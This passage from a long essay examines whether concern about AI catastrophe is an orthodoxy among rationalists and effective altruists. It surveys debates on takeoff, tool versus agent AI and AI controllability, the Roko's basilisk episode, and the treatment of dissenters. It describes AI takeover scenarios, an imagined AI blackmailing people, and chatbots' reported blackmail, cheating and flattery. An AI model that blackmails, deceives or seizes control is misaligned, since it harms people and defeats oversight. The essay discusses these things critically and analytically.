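3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless such a takeoff begins from a design that someone has proved safe, it will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

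Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the claim about random minds plausible. He thought human values were robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a rapid takeoff possible, but only after an AI had obviously matched a very intelligent human, and he had no firm idea how it would turn out. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he complained that the institute had shown a disaster to be possible and then talked as if it were likely.

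Sympathisers of the institute objected that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They worried less that an AI's roughly human values would drift than that programmers would fail to give it such values in the first place. The correction was fair, and Goertzel partly agreed with it. He called human values "nebulous and fuzzy" and doubted that anyone could state them precisely enough to prove a machine safe. The institute thought that nobody should build an AGI until someone had solved this problem, but Goertzel thought that theory alone would not solve it. He wanted to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, study how they behaved, and then let humanity decide whether to go on. He also saw harm in waiting, because people die every day of diseases that an advanced AI might cure.

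Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down is awkward for the institute. When members press a conclusion on outsiders but can support it only with a vast collection of essays, it is hard for anyone to find the weak step. The rebukes he received are also some evidence of an orthodoxy, at least among the institute's followers. But he believed only "a rather small subset" of futurists held the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil as people who knew it well and did not accept it. Some readers doubted he was right about Bostrom, who later wrote the most influential book on the danger.

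In January 2012 Goertzel debated the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with a long list of points on which they seemed to agree, including that AGI was likely this century, that it would completely transform the world, that it might destroy humanity, and that people would have to take care to make it go well. They disagreed about goals. Goertzel usually defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whatever the goals are. Yet he felt that rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals, and that an AI that wanted such a universe would be acting intelligently if it made one.

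Muehlhauser had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Goertzel offered only an intuition. It resembled the one Yudkowsky had acted on in the 1990s, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is worth doing. But showing that an AI could have a monstrous goal does not show that the AIs people actually build are likely to have one.

### Karnofsky's three objections

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the danger of AI seriously. In a post for GiveWell (2010) he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people dismissed the subject. But he did not think that donating to the Singularity Institute was a good way to help. Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, a forum closely associated with the institute.

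Unlike Goertzel, Karnofsky attacked the structure of the argument. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" and use it to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with what people want. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had done so, and that a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. The proof might contain an error, the goals might have unforeseen consequences, or the AI might have a false picture of the world. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove their schemes secure, and they still find such mistakes.

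Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build AGI as what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result. Since nearly all software can run as a tool, he expected that AGI could too, and that people could use it to study safety before they built any agents. He was most bothered that the institute assumed, with hardly any argument, that any AGI would be an agent.

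He also thought the institute's scenario combined many assumptions, and he saw an over 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Together, his two figures imply a less than 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that the theory would both matter and work.

In response to the point about tools, Yudkowsky argued that people could not check many of the plans a superhuman program would produce, even though "Just display the plan" sounds simple in English. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might have to trust it. If the designers asked for plans that users can understand, a program that searches for the explanation users rate highest might find a misleading one, even if nobody designed it to deceive. He added that most software already acts without asking permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture,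 and trading programs buy shares within microseconds.

In the official response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) added that even if six teams are careful and build only tools, a seventh can build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He thought that a team reckless enough to do so would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security.

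Both sides were partly right. Companies built language models with very broad abilities and sold them first as programs that answer questions, which is close to what Karnofsky had described. They then turned the same models into agents because customers wanted work done, which was the incentive Muehlhauser had pointed to.

Muehlhauser also denied that the institute's case depended on a rapid takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and will not necessarily do what people like, that people can improve the odds, and that they should start now because the work may take a long time. Each of these claims is easy to accept, but together they only justify research and give no reason to expect a catastrophe. Hanson had complained in 1998 that Vinge defended a modest thesis while the dramatic one made the idea famous, and the institute was open to the same criticism.

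However, Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it had been badly run. The criticism of its management included the theft in 2009 of nearly $119,000, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky suspected that supporters attributed disagreement to other people's inferior rationality instead of re-examining their own case. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute's people, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were. He also thanked Karnofsky and published a list of the institute's faults, which leaders who treat their doctrine as beyond question do not usually do.

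Karnofsky then changed his mind about much of this. He had assumed that AI experts knew of good reasons not to worry and had not bothered to state them. As he got to know the field, he concluded that no such body of expertise existed. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how he went from sceptic to advocate. This change was a major reason why Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to lead, began funding work on AI risk. He was not certain that he had been right to change his mind. His conversion shows that a careful opponent could come to share the concern, but it settled little about tools and agents, since it rested mainly on how he interpreted the experts' silence. It also led to funding that made it easier for people who shared the concern to build careers on it.

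### Disagreement among safety researchers

By 2022 the danger of AI had become a respectable subject. The blog Astral Codex Ten described how a hobby of "a few weird transhumanists" had grown into a well-funded field with teams at leading companies and universities. Those teams reported slow but encouraging progress. Yudkowsky, who had helped to create the field, told them their solutions would fail. He was a dissenter again, this time because he was more pessimistic than the rest of the field.

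Yudkowsky once tried to settle such disagreements by asking people which step they rejected. Caplan (2016), an economist outside the field, reprinted Yudkowsky's list with his own answers. The list began with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, illustrated by an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which takes people apart for their atoms without hating them. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Someone who agrees with that could still put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 99%, because it leaves open how hard it is to make an AI nice on purpose. Most of the later disagreement among safety researchers is about that difficulty.

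In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who had argued with him about takeoff speeds the year before, replied within weeks with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, that there might be no clear warning, and that much of the research on AI safety did not address the main difficulties. On these points he was far closer to Yudkowsky than to most people who work in AI.

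Christiano thought Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people must succeed the first time an AI is powerful enough to defeat them with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. He accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because weaker systems will make similar mistakes on a smaller scale and can help with the research. He also objected to comparing AI training with evolution, which gave people desires that have little to do with having the most descendants. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want. In his view, humans carefully bred to be friendly and obedient would probably be both, at least up to about the level of ability people have today.

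Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, put the opposing view that same month. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would suddenly extend to all kinds of new situations, while the good behaviour it had learned in training would not. If so, tests on weaker systems would show good behaviour until just before it mattered. This is a serious worry because nobody has found a way to rule it out by testing weaker systems, but for the same reason, no amount of good behaviour from today's systems could count much against it.

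Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, both AI safety researchers, went much further than Christiano in late 2023. They considered an AI takeover very unlikely and argued that AI is easy to control, because a developer can look inside an AI, rewire it, and rerun the same situation a thousand times to see how it responds, none of which an employer can do with a worker. They also argued that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years, so an AI trained on human writing should pick them up before it becomes capable of much harm.

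Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had assumed future AI would resemble the language models of 2023. He expected a different kind of AI, which would learn by pursuing goals more as a brain does, and he thought their optimism would not apply to it. He also pointed out that having access to every number inside a network is very different from understanding what the numbers do. Their argument about values has another weakness. The orthogonality thesis concerns what an AI cares about, and an AI that understands human morality perfectly might not act on it. Their best evidence is that language models mostly behave as their trainers intend, which early writers on the subject expected to be harder to achieve.

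### The reception of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to the general public in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers who use anything like current methods cannot choose what an AI will end up wanting. In their example, evolution selected people who ate energy-rich food, and nobody could have predicted that the result would be a species that likes ice cream. A superhuman AI would likewise want strange things, and its pursuit of them would kill people as a side effect. Engineers would have to solve the problem while AI was still weak, and the solution would have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

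Some of the sharpest criticism came from readers who already took the danger seriously. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the authors had not done enough to update arguments they had formed before modern AI existed. Reviews on the Effective Altruism Forum were mixed.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were harsher. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but they also know the community's arguments well. In November 2025 they wrote that the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book contradicted its thesis. The book had cited chatbots' blackmail, cheating, flattery of users and praise of Hitler as signs of alien motives. Barnett and his colleagues replied that humans do all of these things. They also argued that evolution can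 adjust only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network. They thought training was more like a person's upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. Children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, usually grow up to condemn it too.

They also raised Christiano's point about learning from failure. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it cannot conquer the world. They expected AIs to spend a long time at a similar stage, when people could find and correct problems. Their most serious charge was that the theory explained every observation after the fact but predicted none, and so was closer to theology than to science.

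Defenders answered that training gives developers less control than it seems to. Training adjusts every connection, but it follows a simple rule and a score that developers choose largely by trial and error. Defenders also denied that an AI's preferences have to be alien, pointing out that Hitler's were human and that a superhuman AI with only human faults could be a disaster. This is a good reply to the claim that humanlike AI would be safe. But defenders who make it give up part of the book's argument, because if AIs acquire humanlike motives from their training, developers have more influence over those motives than Yudkowsky and Soares allowed.

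One reader of the critique objected more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares are only the best-known people who warn of catastrophe, and that refuting them does not refute everyone else. Christiano, for instance, had described a future in which people gradually hand over decisions to systems that pursue poor substitutes for what people want, with no sudden coup. Others worry mainly that a small group of humans will use AI to seize power.

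How much this reply helps depends on how the arguments fit together. If a conclusion needs four premises, refuting one of them is enough to defeat it. But if there are three independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and ruling out one route still leaves almost 10%. Some of the arguments are incompatible, since a sudden takeover by one system would leave no time for a gradual loss of control, so this calculation does not work for them. People who meet every refutation by moving to another argument may also never notice that they are losing. They can avoid this by saying beforehand how much each argument contributes to their worry, but few of them do.

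In these disputes, Goertzel, Karnofsky and Christiano all accepted that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and even Belrose and Pope did not call it impossible. Among rationalists and safety researchers, the belief that catastrophe is possible comes close to meeting the first condition for an orthodoxy, near-universal agreement. The belief that catastrophe is probable does not, because prominent members have rejected it in every period and still argue about it.

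### What a signature can hide

The public has had few chances to see these differences. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts considered AI as grave a threat to human survival as nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025) object in *Making AI Inevitable* that he presented one view as the uniform judgement of experts who are deeply divided.

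Fisher and Severini distinguished two disagreements among experts. One is about whether AGI would be a blessing or a threat, and the other is about whether AI is on course to transform society at all. They thought the public debate neglects the second, which depends on beliefs about history and technological change as much as on technical knowledge. They quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, as saying that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in temperament and that he was himself "mildly depressed".

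The study did not survey the signatories, so it cannot show how far they disagreed with one another, but the list of names gives some idea. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and all three went on building more powerful systems. The sentence they signed contained no probability of extinction and no call to stop, so a person could sign it believing that extinction was likely, or that it was very unlikely but still worth preventing.

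In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a much more demanding statement. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories had very different politics and included Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

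People could also sign this statement for different reasons. One may fear extinction, while another may object mainly to the power superintelligence would give a few technology companies. The signatures therefore show who wants development to stop for now, but not how likely the signers think a catastrophe is.

People who accept the danger also disagree about whether to build the technology. Hinton signed a call for a ban, while others who take the danger seriously work for companies developing more powerful AI. One of them is Karnofsky, who warned in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's plans would make a catastrophe more likely. According to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, he now helps design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more powerful models.

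## What happens to members who dissent?

Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute in 2012 doesn't seem to have harmed him. For a long time it had more votes than any other post on LessWrong, and he went on to direct much of the funding for work on AI risk. But he already ran his own organisation and didn't need the institute's approval. People who depend on the community for readers, work or friends have more to lose. A rebuke like the ones Hanson complained of in 1998 is a small penalty compared with a ban or a lost grant.

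### How votes treat unpopular views

LessWrong asks members in its FAQ to upvote posts and comments they want to see more of and downvote those they want to see less of. The home page ranks new posts by weighing their vote total, called karma, against their age, so a few early downvotes can bury a post before most readers see it. Members also collect karma from everything they write, and those with more karma cast heavier votes. LessWrong's reason is that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new arrivals.

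The Effective Altruism Forum copied this system. One member, commenting on the forum poll *Vote power should scale with karma*, said a new member's strong vote was worth 2 points and a high-karma member's was worth 8. On those figures, one high-karma member can cancel the strong upvotes of four new members. The commenter thought the gap was too wide and had seen a couple of heavy votes sink reasonable comments. Another member replied that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable and that posts with negative scores usually deserved them. But members gain voting power by writing things that earlier voters liked, so if voters even slightly favour opinions they share, the system will strengthen whatever majority already exists.

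In 2022 LessWrong began letting readers cast two separate votes on a comment, one for approval and one for agreement. The agreement vote doesn't affect the author's karma or the order of comments, so readers can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. One member said he would be happy with high karma and low agreement, because it would mean he was adding a perspective that others lacked. Another saw +8 for approval and −9 for agreement on his own comment and felt like never commenting again. The change applies only to comments, so voters on a full post, where people usually make their most serious case, still have to express both judgements with one vote.

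LessWrong also limits how often unpopular members can write. Someone whose total karma is −1 or lower can post only one comment a day. The moderator who designed the limits denied that voters punish dissent as such. The moderator's impression, from reading posts every day rather than counting cases, was that strong criticism of the consensus usually gets a lot of upvotes and weak criticism a few downvotes, while weak comments that support the consensus tend to gain a little karma. If that is right, good dissenters do very well on LessWrong, but newcomers who argue badly are soon limited to one comment a day if they oppose the consensus and not if they support it.

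Members with at least 50 karma can also delete comments under their own personal blog posts and ban people from replying there. For front-page posts, the threshold is 2,000. Authors have to announce a moderation style first, and one of the options, "Reign of Terror", lets them delete anything they find annoying. A public log records deletions and bans, which makes abuse easier to spot. The site generally keeps divisive subjects and discussions of the community itself off the front page. An essay that disputes the danger of AI can therefore appear on the front page, but one that accuses LessWrong of dogmatism will usually reach fewer people.

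Some Reddit moderators exclude sceptics more openly. When r/accelerate grew in 2025, its moderators presented it as a pro-AI alternative to r/singularity, which they thought opponents of the technology had overrun. They banned people who wanted to slow AI down, whereas r/singularity did not require members to take a side. The ban is a clear penalty for dissent, but a banned person loses access to only one forum among many. The bans also make agreement on r/accelerate uninformative, because they remove people who disagree.

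### The post that Yudkowsky deleted

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument against Yudkowsky's proposal that a superhuman AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Roko argued that such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because it could then do more good. It might therefore adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known about the danger from AI but had not given all their spare money to reducing it, since people who foresaw this policy would give more. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, which would make even reading it dangerous. He concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

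Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an account from within the community, explains how Roko tried to answer the obvious objection that a future punishment cannot change what people did in the past. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Refusing pays better whatever the other copy does, so the standard theory of rational choice recommends it, and both end up with $1. But identical programs make identical choices, so a program that takes this into account will cooperate and get $10.

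Yudkowsky had devised a decision theory based on this reasoning. The two programs don't have to run at the same time, so Roko suggested that a future AI could use the same kind of link to blackmail people who could predict its behaviour.

Most commenters rejected the argument. As Yudkowsky later explained, nobody knows nearly enough about a future AI to predict it in the necessary detail. The AI would also do better if people believed the threat and it never used any resources to carry it out.

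At the time, though, Yudkowsky replied partly in capital letters and called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject. He said he wanted to spare readers "horrible nightmares", which Roko said one person at the institute had already had, and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. In 2014 he wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had never believed the argument, but had worried that some variant of it might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. He gave this explanation after years of ridicule, but even in 2010 he had doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. The ban lasted several years and had ended by late 2015.

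The ban made the argument famous. An editor at RationalWiki, a website often critical of LessWrong, inferred from the ban that LessWrong members believed the argument, and members could not discuss the mistake on their own site. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Many retellings also reversed Roko's conclusion and presented the argument as a reason to give the institute money. RationalWiki's own article, *Roko's basilisk*, more carefully claims that leading contributors to LessWrong disown the basilisk but hold the transhumanist beliefs it depends on. LessWrong's wiki now lists the episode among the standard criticisms of the site.

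There is little evidence that more than a few members believed in the basilisk, although critics usually cite it to show that members believed something absurd. The episode is better evidence of the founder's power over discussion. Roko had criticised Yudkowsky's plan, and Yudkowsky, the founder, removed the criticism and closed the subject for years. He said he did so because the idea was dangerous, which is believable because Karnofsky's much more damaging attack, posted two years later, was left up. Still, members in 2010 could not have known which subject he would consider dangerous next.

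### Cremer and Kemp

The most serious complaints about lost money and careers come from effective altruism, where a handful of funders pay for most of the work on existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, early-career researchers, the latter at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they said defines a catastrophe by a moral vision that most people do not share. They wanted a wider range of researchers in the field and more democratic control over its policies.

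Cremer and Kemp described their paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was version 28. More than twenty people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they expected them to disagree. They wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. They said that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication for fear that criticising central figures would cost them grants, and that other people had thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with it. They also praised many of the effective altruists who had read the paper, and said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

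Several people who controlled funding replied. Will MacAskill said he was sorry and invited proposals for more work criticising effective altruism. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had warned the scholars about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the largest funder in the field. These replies suggest that the scholars may have misjudged the funders. But the belief that criticism is dangerous can silence people just as effectively when it is false, and junior researchers usually rely on their seniors to tell them what is safe.

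Other readers thought the paper had earned its bad reception. In one of the most upvoted comments, a critic wrote that it covered too many subjects and asserted more than it argued. He said, for instance, that it questioned the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but did not give the case for that policy. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to identify weak evidence and open questions, as a research agenda does, and that nobody expected papers closer to the orthodox view to answer every possible objection. The critic also argued that funders may rightly withdraw support from people who repeatedly make bad arguments, though he did not think this paper justified doing so. Others answered that it is hard to separate judging someone's research from disagreeing with its conclusions.

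It is hard to tell whether a paper was rejected for dissenting, because a fair referee and a dogmatic one might both reject it and say that it was badly argued. Better evidence would come from seeing how the same reviewers treated an equally ambitious paper that defended the usual view. Cremer and Kemp said that reviewers' reactions depended mostly on how strongly they identified with effective altruism, which suggests bias. But they were judging the reception of their own work, and they published no figures.

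A later commenter wrote that Émile Torres, a prominent public opponent of the field, had originally been a co-author of the paper. The commenter thought this explained why some reviewers had found it hostile and asked whether its authors hated longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Another member replied that Torres's involvement would not have made such questions any more reasonable.

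Cremer later wrote about the experience in a *Vox* essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), saying that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting". When Griffes (2023) linked to the essay on the forum, one reader thought many of her concerns were legitimate and hoped she would not give up on the community. Cremer, who posts as CarlaZoeC, said in a separate comment that she still did not spend her time on the forum. In 2024 she and Kemp published their paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by researchers at the Cambridge centre. Their ideas therefore remained part of the field's literature, and the consequences they described were mostly personal.

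### Prizes for critics and critics without names

Effective altruists also pay people to criticise them, which few movements do. In 2022 they ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of the movement's ideas and work. The top prizes went to technical critiques, including one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations and one of a model that many members relied on to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

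*Doing EA Better*, a long post published by anonymous authors in January 2023, argued that this openness had limits. An extract, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, distinguished "shallow" critiques, such as the claim that the movement should rate a project 12% higher, from "deep" ones, which suggest that something fundamental is wrong or challenge powerful people. It said that members who made deep critiques risked losing funding, and that some critics had learned to pretend to be stupid and disguise their objections as questions.

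The best example in *Doing EA Better* was an entry in the 2022 contest. Its author, who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, warned about the movement's financial conflicts of interest, particularly its reliance on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing. About two months after the contest closed, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. *Doing EA Better* added that a forum comment with evidence against Bankman-Fried had received so many downvotes that its writer deleted it.

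The judges clearly missed an important warning. That doesn't prove they punished it, since most entries lost and the judges did not know what was about to happen. The downvoted comment is stronger evidence of a penalty, because its writer had brought evidence and withdrew it in response to hostility.

Some readers rejected the distinction between shallow and deep critiques. One argued that *Doing EA Better* assumed effective altruists ignored anti-capitalist arguments because they were closed-minded, when they might have considered those arguments and found them weak. Another asked for an example of a good deep critique that had received too little attention. A third had written a deep critique under a pseudonym for other reasons, and suggested that people may use pseudonyms partly because the forum takes anonymous criticism seriously. *Doing EA Better* had more than 250 points, so the voting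 system had not buried it.

One sceptic asked ConcernedEAs, a group posting anonymously from a shared account on the forum, which major critics apart from Cremer and Kemp had suffered serious personal consequences. The group answered that there would naturally be few examples, because frightened people do not publish. Fear can hide its own effects in this way, but members who have no objections are silent too, so silence alone does not show that members are afraid. A couple of people in the group had themselves left the movement in disappointment or been pushed out, but readers could not check their stories without knowing who they were. The group said they would probably stay anonymous until the movement showed by some "costly signals" that public criticism would not harm them.

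Criticism of all kinds is common on the forum. JWS wrote in *JWS's Shortform* in 2023 that many people found the forum frightening because there was so much criticism. This can discourage dissenters, but it also discourages people with ordinary opinions, so it is not a penalty for denying the group's premises.

### Agreement without pressure

People can also come to agree without being threatened, through deference, which means adopting an opinion because someone they respect holds it. Deference is often sensible, since nobody has time to investigate every question about AI, and a newcomer who disagrees with an experienced researcher is usually wrong. One commenter on Cremer and Kemp's post objected to calling anyone a leader of the movement, and said that MacAskill's opinion was no more important than anyone else's. Another replied that people were right to pay more attention to MacAskill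 because he was smarter than the first commenter and had spent longer on the subject.

Counting the resulting opinions as if they were independent overstates the evidence behind them. Suppose that each member who investigates a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of getting it right, and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If five members investigate separately and agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5⁵, or about 8 to 1. If 95 others then copy them, a survey will show a hundred people who agree, but the odds will still be 8 to 1. If all hundred had investigated independently and reached the same answer, the odds would be more than 10¹⁷ to 1. A newcomer who sees the survey may assume that the opinions are independent, defer to them, and make the agreement look even stronger.

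LessWrong's commenting guidelines ask people to give their own perspective instead of citing a consensus or an authority. But the site gives more weight to respected members' votes and recommends Yudkowsky's essays to newcomers as core reading. *Doing EA Better* urged effective altruists not to assume that the people in charge were smarter than them.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how such habits spread by analysing four of the community's activities: its forums and career advice, its forecasting, its safety research and its prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and have joined several overlapping groups into one community with shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. For example, a student might discover the subject on a forum, follow career advice from the community's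 members, win a prize that they judge and take a job at an organisation that they fund, without anyone needing to punish the student for disagreeing.

Their study explains how the community's practices could build and sustain a consensus, but it is limited as evidence of orthodoxy because it does not measure how much members' opinions change after they join. Many members probably sought out the forums and career programmes because they were already worried about AI. Established sciences also train students, award prizes and fund work that their leading members consider promising, so these practices alone do not distinguish a dogmatic field from a healthy one.

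### People who left quietly

Nearly all the evidence about penalties comes from people who spoke up. Cremer and Kemp's criticism and *Doing EA Better* came from people who cared enough to write at length, and their readers cared enough to answer. Someone who doubted that superintelligence was coming, got a few cold replies and drifted away would have left almost no trace, and neither would someone who got bored. The community's surveys miss both because they recruit mostly through its own forums and events.

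Researchers could use LessWrong's records to follow everyone who joined in a given year and check whether people who disputed a basic premise in their first few comments left sooner than people who wrote equally well in support of it. They could also ask inactive members why they stopped. Funders could compare grant decisions for critics and non-critics with similar qualifications, but this would miss researchers who never applied because a senior colleague had warned them not to. Small groups whose members live and work together need closer investigation, because leaving one can mean losing both a home and an income, and some former members have described abuse.

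## Is belief in the singularity religious?

A group can treat its dissenters well and still hold beliefs that work much as a religion does. Critics have likened belief in the singularity to religion since at least 1998, when Brin compared believers' hopes to older dreams of transcendence. Some critics mean that believers hope for what religious people hope for, such as eternal life. Others mean that these hopes descend from Christianity, and others that believers have no evidence and rely on faith. The last criticism would be the most damaging if true, because a lack of evidence would make the belief unreasonable whatever its content or history.

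### Lanier and the "resplendent dogma"

The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier made the charge from inside the computer industry in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He wrote that he had spent twenty years inside a revolution "but on the outside of its resplendent dogma". He called the dogma "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs that belong to it:

1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
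2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience either doesn't exist or doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their size and speed.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm everything else, people included, perhaps in about 2020.

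Lanier called the last of these an eschatology, meaning a doctrine about how the world ends. He objected to treating information as the only metaphor for people or evolution, rather than as one good metaphor among others. He considered this the difference between dogmatic religion and humble science.

His account addresses all three conditions for an orthodoxy. He wrote that the first belief was so basic that the inner circle no longer stated it, that most of his colleagues thought the argument about conscious computers was over, and that people resented his disagreement. But he gave no figures, and he was describing the computing elite in general. The resentment also had limits, since *Edge*, the website that published the essay, printed responses from thirteen people, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of his main targets.

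Lanier argued against the predicted upheaval on the grounds that software was not keeping up with hardware. His laptop ten years earlier had taken about an hour to index its files, but his much faster new one took all night. Part of the reason is that the work in a task can grow with the square of the amount of data. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a computer becomes about 100 times faster in ten years, but ten times as much data would use up the entire gain in such a task. Lanier added that the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but don't soon turn into owls. He expected better hardware and mediocre software to produce "a planet of helpdesks".

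Lanier expected bad software to hold AI back much more than it has, but his comparison with religion doesn't depend on that forecast. He compared people trying to prove that a computer could be conscious to earlier thinkers trying to prove that God exists. He also admitted that his own refusal to give computers moral standing rested on faith.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, rejected the label of cybernetic totalist and corrected the date given for the singularity. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and the singularity to come in perhaps 2040 or 2050. He also agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real, and called consciousness the most important question about what exists. Lanier had presented the first five beliefs as steps that people must accept before the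 sixth, so it is awkward for him that Kurzweil, the best-known believer in the sixth, did not accept one of them.

Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the value of hardware doubled about every year. He gave the example of speech recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, and in 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000, which is 10,000 times as many words per dollar. But at his own estimate, programmers became only about six times as productive over those sixteen years, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as faster chips and a larger market. The example shows that products improved enormously, which was part of what Lanier had denied, but it doesn't show that people had become much better at writing software.

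Lanier had also asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether Kurzweil chose the points on his graphs to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier's parody listed the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights, which, if plotted, would show moral progress accelerating towards a singularity in about 1969. Kurzweil answered that adding more points made his trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier could name a calculating device from 1901 that offered better value than one from 2001. That settles the matter for computing, because anyone can look up prices and speeds. Kurzweil's history of life, which put the Cambrian explosion and modern technology on one curve, is still open to Lanier's objection because someone has to decide which events count.

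Kurzweil was much less keen to reject the religious comparison. He wrote that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love. Because people have described God as having these qualities without limit, he concluded that evolution is moving in "a spiritual direction". He also denied that any particular future was inevitable. A critic who calls Kurzweil's belief spiritual is therefore repeating what Kurzweil says, but that doesn't settle whether he holds it dogmatically.

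### How the Extropians took it

Reactions were divided on the Extropians' list, where many people held the beliefs Lanier was attacking. Alambar (2000), in *Cybernetic Totalism?*, called the essay more of a "hit piece" and asked whether anyone was writing a rebuttal. J. R. Molloy thought it "a whining diatribe" by a man frustrated with his computer. Michael Lorrey accused Lanier of "technofascism", by which he meant using government force to stop other people's technology, but the essay does not propose this. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, linked to the essay in *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*. Its editor, who admitted to being uncharitable, summarised the argument as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded".

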